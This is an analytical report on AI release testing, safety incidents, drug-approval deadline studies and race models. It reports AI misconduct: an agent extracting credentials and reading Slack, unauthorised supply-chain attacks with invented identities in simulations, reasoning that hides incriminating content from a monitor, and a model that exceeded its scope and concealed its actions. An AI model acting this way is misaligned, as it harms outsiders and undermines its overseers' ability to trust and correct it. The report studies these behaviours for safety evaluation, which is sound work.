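Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 and Sol received 73, and neither received a grade 4. Only a large sample could have shown this difference. With 5,000 tasks, OpenAI would have expected about three flags for Astra and seven for Sol, a gap that could easily be luck. The replay also gave staff specific cases to study. In one, an employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, although it misbehaved less overall.

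The imitation was good but imperfect. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real turn from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, so the company treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use. A more serious weakness is that the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags may therefore come from reasoning that reveals less. Replaying another 50,000 tasks would not correct for that, or for a model that recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

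Other methods save time by avoiding unnecessary work. OpenAI reuses jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing on each new model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has published optstop, a tool that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise enough. However, AISI also found that an agent's measured abilities changed when it raised the limit on how much computing the agent could use, so a test that cuts agents off early may underestimate what they can do.

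### What outside testers found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had good evidence that Astra respected limits better than its predecessor, Sol. In one test, it gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding system. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

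AISI tested a similar temptation in a different setting and got the opposite ranking. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the tests, which AISI ran before Astra's public release. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, while other models simulated its entire environment. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. Astra carried out these attacks without authorization at a higher rate than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

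*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates from AISI's full report. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did so on a smaller set of tests. Typically, Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it, and invented identities to submit the code for human review. Sometimes it first sent harmless contributions to build trust. It often asked for permission, but AISI's automated reply only told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as consent.

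OpenAI could not have discovered this by repeating its own exercise, because it had planted its targets inside the exercise, while AISI's scenarios offered targets outside it. The idea for AISI's test came from recent accidents in which agents attacked real outsiders during cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such attack, which happened during a test the institute ran.

Clearer instructions also greatly reduced attacks in AISI's tests. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, telling Astra more plainly that anything unlisted was out of scope reduced full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's report, gives lower figures for what AISI had found by then: 60 of 499 runs when the task did not mention internet access, and 2 of 500 when the task more explicitly ruled it out. But two failures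 in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, and that difference matters a great deal for an agent with millions of users.

None of this measures how often Astra attacks anyone in public use. AISI switched off OpenAI's filters on hacking, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

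Outsiders also kept learning what Astra could do after its launch. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model's hacking skills, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. On 1 December, three months after GPT-6 Astra became public, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a harder test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra solved this test too.

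The testing window was, however, long enough to reveal the supply-chain attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its filters and a new monitoring system in place, and summarised AISI's early findings in the accompanying system card. The card did not compare Astra with earlier models on AISI's test. That comparison, which complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol, appeared on 28 September. Delaying the launch by a few weeks would have let customers see both results before they began using the model.

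## Whether public incidents trace back to haste

The supply-chain attacks happened in simulations with testers watching, but other faults reached the public. Seven such incidents between 2023 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare what the developer had changed, how long staff had tested the change, whether anyone had warned the developer, and how quickly the developer corrected the fault. Only one of the seven clearly involves a fault that testers could have found with more time, whereas most would if short schedules were the main cause.

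### Bing and Gemini

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced a rival called Bard. Users soon published long conversations in which Bing insulted or threatened them, and it told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and on 17 February limited each conversation to five questions.

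In November 2022, a user on Microsoft's support forum described rude replies from a test version of Bing's chatbot. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had cautioned Microsoft against rushing it out without more training. Bing is the best example for people who blame the schedule, because a rival was about to launch, OpenAI's warning was about rushing, and testers could have found the fault by talking to the model for longer.

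Google's Gemini chatbot began making images of people in February 2024. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, and Google paused the feature. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that was plainly wrong. The model had also begun refusing harmless requests. A tester who thought to request historical scenes could have found the first fault in an afternoon, but Google did not start restoring the feature until late August. A delay of a few weeks would therefore have helped only if Google had used it to find the problem and then launched without images of people.

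### Two changes to Grok in 2025

Three of the seven incidents involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is part of the social network X, where users can tag it in a post and get a public reply.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt on X to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

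The next day xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its code review for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock, Cheddar reported. This was the second time xAI had publicly blamed an unauthorised change, according to All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*.

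The release schedule had no part in this incident. The change had no launch date to meet, and the person who made it bypassed the checks entirely, so there was no testing period to shorten.

The second incident came eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated code that Grok's replies on X depended on. The update accidentally brought back old instructions the company no longer meant to use, and these changed how Grok interpreted people's posts. Grok then made antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

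The fault lasted sixteen hours, a long time for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI, in its first response, credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly. The promised review of prompts might not have stopped the fault either, because it entered through other code.

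Musk offered different explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which left it open to manipulation. Three days later he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", Maginative reported. The foundation model is the underlying model, before a product team adds its instructions. A few hundred trial replies would have exposed the fault before the update went live if xAI's first account is complete. But if Musk is right about the foundation model, the old instructions brought out a tendency the model already had, and removing it would have required retraining.

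Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had improved "significantly", and xAI released a new model, Grok 4, days after the posts. This timing makes a hurried mistake plausible, but xAI blamed the posts on an update to the existing bot, not on preparations for the launch.

### Grok's sexualised images

The third Grok incident was far larger, and there is much more evidence about what the company knew. In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account ask Grok to alter a photograph. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, dates the launch to 29 December. Users began asking Grok to undress women in other people's photographs. According to The Decoder, requests surged from 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

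Estimates of the total differ because the researchers counted different things. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or at least 41% of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, covered 11 days and included images of men and children. It sorted a sample of 20,000 images with help from AI, judged 65% of them to be sexualised, and scaled this up to about three million. The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Chance alone could move the estimate for children by about a fifth in either direction, and mistakes in judging age could move it further.

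*Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's analysis for the research group AI Forensics, does not depend on either estimate. It covers 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" in a post. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk's companies applied the block only where such images are illegal.

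Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested the new limits with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything.

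Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts led to something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately. X promised to punish users who made illegal content. The Reuters results are hard to reconcile with Musk's explanation, because the reporters used no special technique when they uploaded photographs and made their requests.

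Former employees told the Washington Post that xAI had deliberately changed its policy on sexual material. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI had originally told several teams to skip such material when they labelled training examples, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 the company had relaxed this rule, and Musk was promoting a new measure of success called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. TechSpot reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August.

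Managers also had months of warning. Safety staff at X repeatedly told them that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people. A source told CNN that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok, and several members of the safety team left in the weeks before the surge.

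xAI would have learned little new from more testing. More time might have helped engineers build a different filter, because X's filters caught images of child abuse mainly by matching them against a database of known pictures, and a newly edited photograph has no match. But the company had at least six months between the first public complaints and the December launch, and the former employees' accounts suggest that it wanted fewer restrictions.

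It is debatable whether this was a failure of behavioural safety. Grok broke Musk's publicly stated rule, but it did roughly what a product team would expect after encouraging sexual content and leaving the safeguards weak.

### The incidents side by side

The remaining two cases are OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers were not obviously rushed, since they had tested the new instruction for several weeks. In all seven cases, users were complaining before the developer corrected the fault.

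| Incident | What changed | Testing beforehand | Earlier warning | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | New product | Trial versions; final testing time unclear | From OpenAI and a user | 10 days |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | New feature | Unclear | None known | 3 weeks |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Update to a live model | Stored prompts and an A/B test of unknown length | From expert testers | 3 days |
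| Grok, May 2025 | Live instructions | Review bypassed | None known | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code behind a live system | Unclear | None known | 16 hours |
| Grok images, December 2025 | Feature opened to all X users | Unclear | From X's safety staff, repeatedly | 11 days |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Live instructions | Several weeks | None known | 4 days |

Four of the seven incidents began with a change to something the public was already using. Corrections were slowest for new products and features, partly because the developer had no earlier version to restore and had to limit the product or switch part of it off.

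The next table gives the most likely cause of each incident. Some cases fit two descriptions, and the judgement about whether a longer schedule would have helped is an informed guess.

| Incident | Developer's explanation | Most likely cause | Would a longer schedule have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | Long conversations confused the model | Warning overridden | Probably |
| Gemini images | Tuning for variety ignored some requests | No test existed | Only with a wider range of test requests |
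| GPT-4o | Combined changes weakened the main reward signal | Warning overridden, and no test existed | Possibly, if OpenAI had waited for its sycophancy test |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised change | Live system changed without review | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions returned by accident | Live system changed without adequate review | A few hours of trial use might have been enough |
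| Grok images | Misuse and manipulated prompts | Product choice, with warnings overridden | Only if xAI had wanted stronger filters |
| Claude Code | An instruction with an unexpected effect | The relevant test was not in the set that staff ran | No |

On this evidence, extra weeks before release would probably have prevented one incident and might have prevented one or two more.

People who blame haste could fairly object that this defines it too narrowly. A company in a hurry may also hire too few safety staff, put off building tests and let engineers change a live product without review. The accounts of xAI fit that description. Its staff regularly worked nights and weekends, and Musk was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. But the remedy would then be better review and more staff, and moving a launch date by a month would not provide either.

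The classification also depends heavily on what developers chose to disclose. "Unauthorised change" is a convenient explanation for a company because it makes the fault sound like one person's misconduct. The image case looks different from the other two Grok incidents partly because former employees talked to reporters. If they had talked as freely about the July incident, its cause might look less like an accident.

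### What a list of incidents leaves out

Even a perfect account of all seven cases could not show how much short testing contributes to incidents, because the list contains no successful releases. Suppose developers make 100 releases, 80 after short tests and 20 after long ones, and 5% of each group go badly wrong. Four of the five incidents will follow short tests, even though the length of testing made no difference to the risk. A reader who saw only those five incidents would probably conclude that short tests had increased the risk.

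The number of incidents also depends on how many people use a product. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations will appear about once a week in a product with a million weekly conversations, and about a thousand times a week in one with a billion. The larger product will generate more complaints even if the two models are identical. Since the companies with the most users also release often, a count of incidents can make frequent releases look dangerous when the higher count comes from having more users.

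Grok's failures were unusually easy to see because it posts many of its answers in public. Researchers outside the company could collect tens of thousands of its images, which they could not have done with another chatbot's private conversations. A fault that appears only in private conversations may go unreported for months.

Incident lists are also an unreliable measure of harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents and uses AI to summarise them. One of its entries, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes about three million images as non-consensual. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated the number of sexualised images, which would include pictures that people made of themselves. One entry may also cover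 millions of images and another a few hours of odd replies about South Africa, so the number of entries is a poor measure of harm.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Research on medicines offers the closest statistical evidence, because it includes the approvals that went well. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions on new medicines. The FDA had to decide 90% of applications on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. It had six months for priority drugs, those that significantly improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for others, reduced to 10 after 1997.

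Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known study in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records omitted many too, and he released his raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The corrections lowered the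 ratio between the two rates from nearly five to about three.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed cases matter a lot. If five of the 13 were errors, the rate near deadlines would fall to 9%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the work with more years and more controls. It first checked that the deadlines had changed the FDA's behaviour. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, then fell about twelvefold by the eighth. This peak did not exist before the law. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month, then moved to the tenth when the deadline did. This is good evidence that reviewers were responding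 to the deadline.

The researchers then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. The odds of a new black box warning, meaning the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for other drugs. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are rare, so this second figure is much less reliable than it looks.

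The association could also arise because difficult drugs take longer to review. Such drugs would tend to reach the deadline, and would cause more trouble later even if nobody hurried. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing drugs approved near a deadline with similar drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and they report that the association held. Data from the FDA's advisory committees led them to suspect that reviewers had too little time at the end to settle the label warnings and plan how to manage the risks.

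Economists at the FDA disagreed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 paper contained clear errors and omitted obvious confounding variables, other factors that could produce the same pattern. Using their own data and controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that the later problems generally could not be detected during review. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reported that the 2017 study covered more than 200 drugs, of which 11 left the market and 30 received new warnings, and that closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome. With so few events, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the FDA had a reason to welcome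 the result.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) found a smaller effect in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. They also counted the FDA's public safety communications, which gave them 123 events to analyse. Medicines approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many events, with a plausible range from 1.19 to 3.05.

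Medicines that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, perhaps because reviewers passed the easy cases quickly. This result doesn't support the idea that short reviews are dangerous. The drug research is better evidence against fixed deadlines that arrive before reviewers are ready. For AI, it suggests that a five-day test that ends when the testers are satisfied may be safer than a five-week test cut short by a launch date.

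Some of the same pressure may exist without any formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. December had nearly 19% of approvals. Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reported harms, including deaths, and the December effect was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year. The paper found no sign that December's drugs were more complex. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, a problem that also affects lists of AI incidents. The paper therefore included a check on US data that adjusted for how widely each drug was used.

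Cohen and colleagues could not tell whether the rush made patients worse off overall, because they did not measure the benefit of getting a drug sooner.

Together, the drug studies make a modest effect likely, probably closer to a doubling of risk than to the fivefold difference first reported. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Companies have usually tested a drug on people for five to ten years before it reaches the FDA, and the deadline shortens only the review of the results. A rushed AI launch can shorten the tests themselves, which might make the effect larger. But developers can correct a released model within hours, which isn't possible with a drug that patients have already taken.

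### What a similar study of AI releases would need

Researchers would first need a full list of releases, including small updates, changes to system prompts, and releases where nothing went wrong. For each release, they would need the date of the first testable version, the date testers received the final version, the planned launch date, and any changes to that date. They could then distinguish a short test from one that a deadline cut off.

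Researchers would also need to measure faults the same way for every release. Press reports are unsuitable for the reasons above. Counting rollbacks and emergency changes to instructions would be better, although a careful developer may make more of them because it notices problems sooner. The best measure would be a fixed set of conversations and tasks that outsiders run on every release, with part of it kept secret so developers can't train for it. The researchers could then compare each model's failure rate with its predecessor's and count the regressions.

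The study would need a large sample if it counted only serious incidents. If rushing raised their rate from 5% to 15%, as in the corrected drug figures, researchers would need about 140 rushed releases and 140 others for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If rushing only doubled the rate to 10%, they would need about 430 of each. The fixed tests would need far fewer releases, because they would give every release a score instead of recording only whether a rare incident occurred.

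The hardest part would be finding an equivalent of the FDA's deadlines, which came from outside the companies and applied to every drug of the same class. AI developers choose their own release dates and can give a worrying model more time, so longer testing would look dangerous because the riskiest models received it. Researchers could look for launches that a company moved up because of a rival's event, and compare them with the same company's other releases, adjusting for how new each model was. This comparison would still be imperfect, since companies may save their most ambitious models for such moments. Developers already have most of the necessary dates, but they would have to disclose them for the launches that went well too.

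## Whether a developer can afford to slow down

Any AI developer could give its testers another month, but people who blame short schedules argue that competition leaves little choice, because a developer that waits may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. If they are right, careful managers can't solve the problem alone, and persuading one company to test for longer will achieve little. Researchers have studied this argument with simplified games, and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 partly test it.

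### A race between two firms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the simplest version of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

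A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The game's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If two firms with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 don't know how capable either of them is, and both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. A firm that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/1.5, or 0.67 points. Winning is worth s and losing is worth nothing, so the firm gains 0.67 × s points. But its AI is now one point more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it also loses 0.5 points. The gain equals the loss at s = 0.75. The general formula for n firms is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of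 1.

The winner therefore causes a disaster 25% of the time. Both firms would prefer that both be completely safe, because each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would rise from 0.375 to 0.5. Neither firm can achieve this alone, because the other would cut its precautions and win more often.

Now suppose both firms know that A's capability is 1.2 and B's is 0.9. A can win with a safety level of 0.3, because B could tie only by abandoning all precautions. If A were more careful, B could overtake it by taking more risk, so A settles for 0.3 and a 70% risk of disaster. With a smaller lead, A would have to settle for even less safety.

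Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 1.5:

| Race | No firm knows any capability | Each firm knows its own | Every firm knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two firms, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five firms, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

When two firms are bitter rivals, the danger doubles if they know each other's capability. A firm that can see a rival just behind it gives up most of the moderate precautions it would take if it didn't know whether the race was close. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

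### Firms that can react to each other

Those teams choose once and never respond to a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is a fraction of full speed. There is no danger unless the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, in which case the firm risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

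A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's advances. Whether the firms race depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike when both go at full speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), restraint cannot last, because even together the two firms do better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain restraint, and racing regardless of the danger no longer pays. Between these limits, either racing or restraint can last.

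With α = 2, β = 1 and safety knowledge advancing at half of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one such case, a firm with a small lead slows to the safe speed until its rival catches up, then races again. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, so a firm that cares only about profit would refuse to slow down. If safety knowledge advanced at 90% of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms could keep pacing at a much lower hazard.

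Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can't see each other's internal models until deployment. A firm can then secretly break an understanding to slow down. If the safe pace is half of full speed and rivals take four months to notice, the firm gains a lead equal to two months of full-speed work. Longer delays make pacing harder to sustain, at least when the hazard is in the middle range. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), covers firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms cannot observe each other well, each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

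This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing a rival's progress increases the danger. The results differ because firms in the later game can retaliate. When firms can see each other's progress, a leader with a close rival is encouraged to take risks, but firms can also tell when one of them breaks an agreement. AI developers release repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the later game is probably the better guide.

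Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could make internal progress visible sooner. The pilots at OpenAI have done little of this so far because Transluce, for example, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### How much competition adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the pressure on developers to move fast. In the model, three laboratories progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake, but a commercial prize tends to go to whichever lab arrives early. Each lab therefore keeps the whole benefit of its speed but bears only a third of the danger it adds.

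| Arrangement | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest to make racing labs go at that speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it doesn't forecast one or show that competition is that strong. Gan also finds that competition for the prize explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule when the starting probability of catastrophe is 25%.

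The same assumptions give an estimate of how much a lab loses from a short delay. In Gan's baseline, a lab that arrives a year before a rival has about 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning the prize. If one of three equal labs arrives two months late, its chance falls from 33% to 30%. The prize makes up half the value at stake, so the late lab's expected value falls by about 5%. A company could rationally accept that loss to avoid a serious failure, but not to remove a minor fault.

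Slowing down also does less good when one lab does it alone than when all labs slow by the same amount. In the baseline, rivals don't respond if one lab slows slightly, and they only partly match it if it slows a lot. A lab that waits therefore bears the full loss from waiting but prevents only part of the danger.

### How people behave in an artificial race

Experiments with people are a useful check on game-theoretic models, in which firms calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned the player more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. Each race lasted at least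 five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

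They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. This result held across versions of the analysis. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but chance alone would produce a pattern that strong about one time in 20 in one version of the analysis and one in nine in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

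Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The participants also played for themselves in a short game, with no colleagues to object and no reputation to lose. Still, people who blame competition would expect participants to copy a rival's unsafe choice.

### Where real releases differ

These games all model how fast firms build AI, but a release schedule determines when the public gets it. A developer that holds back a finished model can still use it internally to help continue its research. It loses sales and user feedback but doesn't necessarily fall behind technically. A developer should therefore lose less by delaying a release than by slowing development, but a delay also does less to reduce the dangers that arise inside the company.

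The games also make finishing first very valuable, but in practice a customer can switch to a better model next month, and a developer that misses one launch can compete in the next. Gan partly allows for this by making an early arrival helpful but not decisive. The advantage of launching first may last longer where switching is hard, for example if a company has built its software around one developer's agent.

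*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues' game gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, as if the disaster harmed them all equally. But a chatbot that flatters people or an agent that deletes files harms its own users first, and its developer faces the complaints and lawsuits. This gives the developer a selfish reason for caution, though only about faults that customers notice and dislike. The games leave this reason out, so the experiment, where players risked only their own setback, is more realistic in this respect.

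Finally, the games assume that every precaution puts a developer at a disadvantage. But a business that gives an agent access to its email and files is paying partly for the agent to stay within its authorised scope, so time spent on repairs may improve sales.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The company had expected it to be much better at working without human help. It would have followed GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned the release for October and could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. News of the cancellation broke that day.

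Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Journal two reasons: the model didn't follow its instructions closely enough, and it showed "higher levels of deception". In internal tests it used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignment without asking permission. It also tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) says the New York Times also reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model did not meet its safety standards.

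Both faults were regressions. OpenAI had released everyday chat models earlier in the year despite regressions in its tests, but it held GPT-6.1 back. This may have been because of the kind of faults involved. An agent that exceeds its permissions can do damage that a rollback won't undo, and one that conceals its actions makes every later check less reliable. OpenAI was also comparing GPT-6.1 with a high standard. GPT-6 Astra had never attacked the off-limits target in OpenAI's own test, so GPT-6.1 could be worse than GPT-6 Astra without being worse than the models people were using in the summer.

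OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed less than two months after the planned launch. Kelly and colleagues had included it in their results on easy questions by late November. OpenAI lost a launch at its own conference and some of the benefit of its spending on training. Any lost sales are hard to estimate but were probably modest, since customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old when OpenAI cancelled the upgrade.

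This is strong evidence against the claim that competition prevents a leading developer from holding back a model. It also shows how a fast schedule can make a delay less harmful to the developer, as Mozilla's engineers found with Firefox. A company that has a recent model on sale and is preparing another loses little by skipping one.

It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do the same for other faults. Business customers would have been angry to find an agent hiding its actions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to stop. The company was also under unusual scrutiny that summer. A model that made users more dependent on it would present a harder choice to a company with usage targets like those of the 2025 "Code Orange".

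### Earlier delays and the pauses in training

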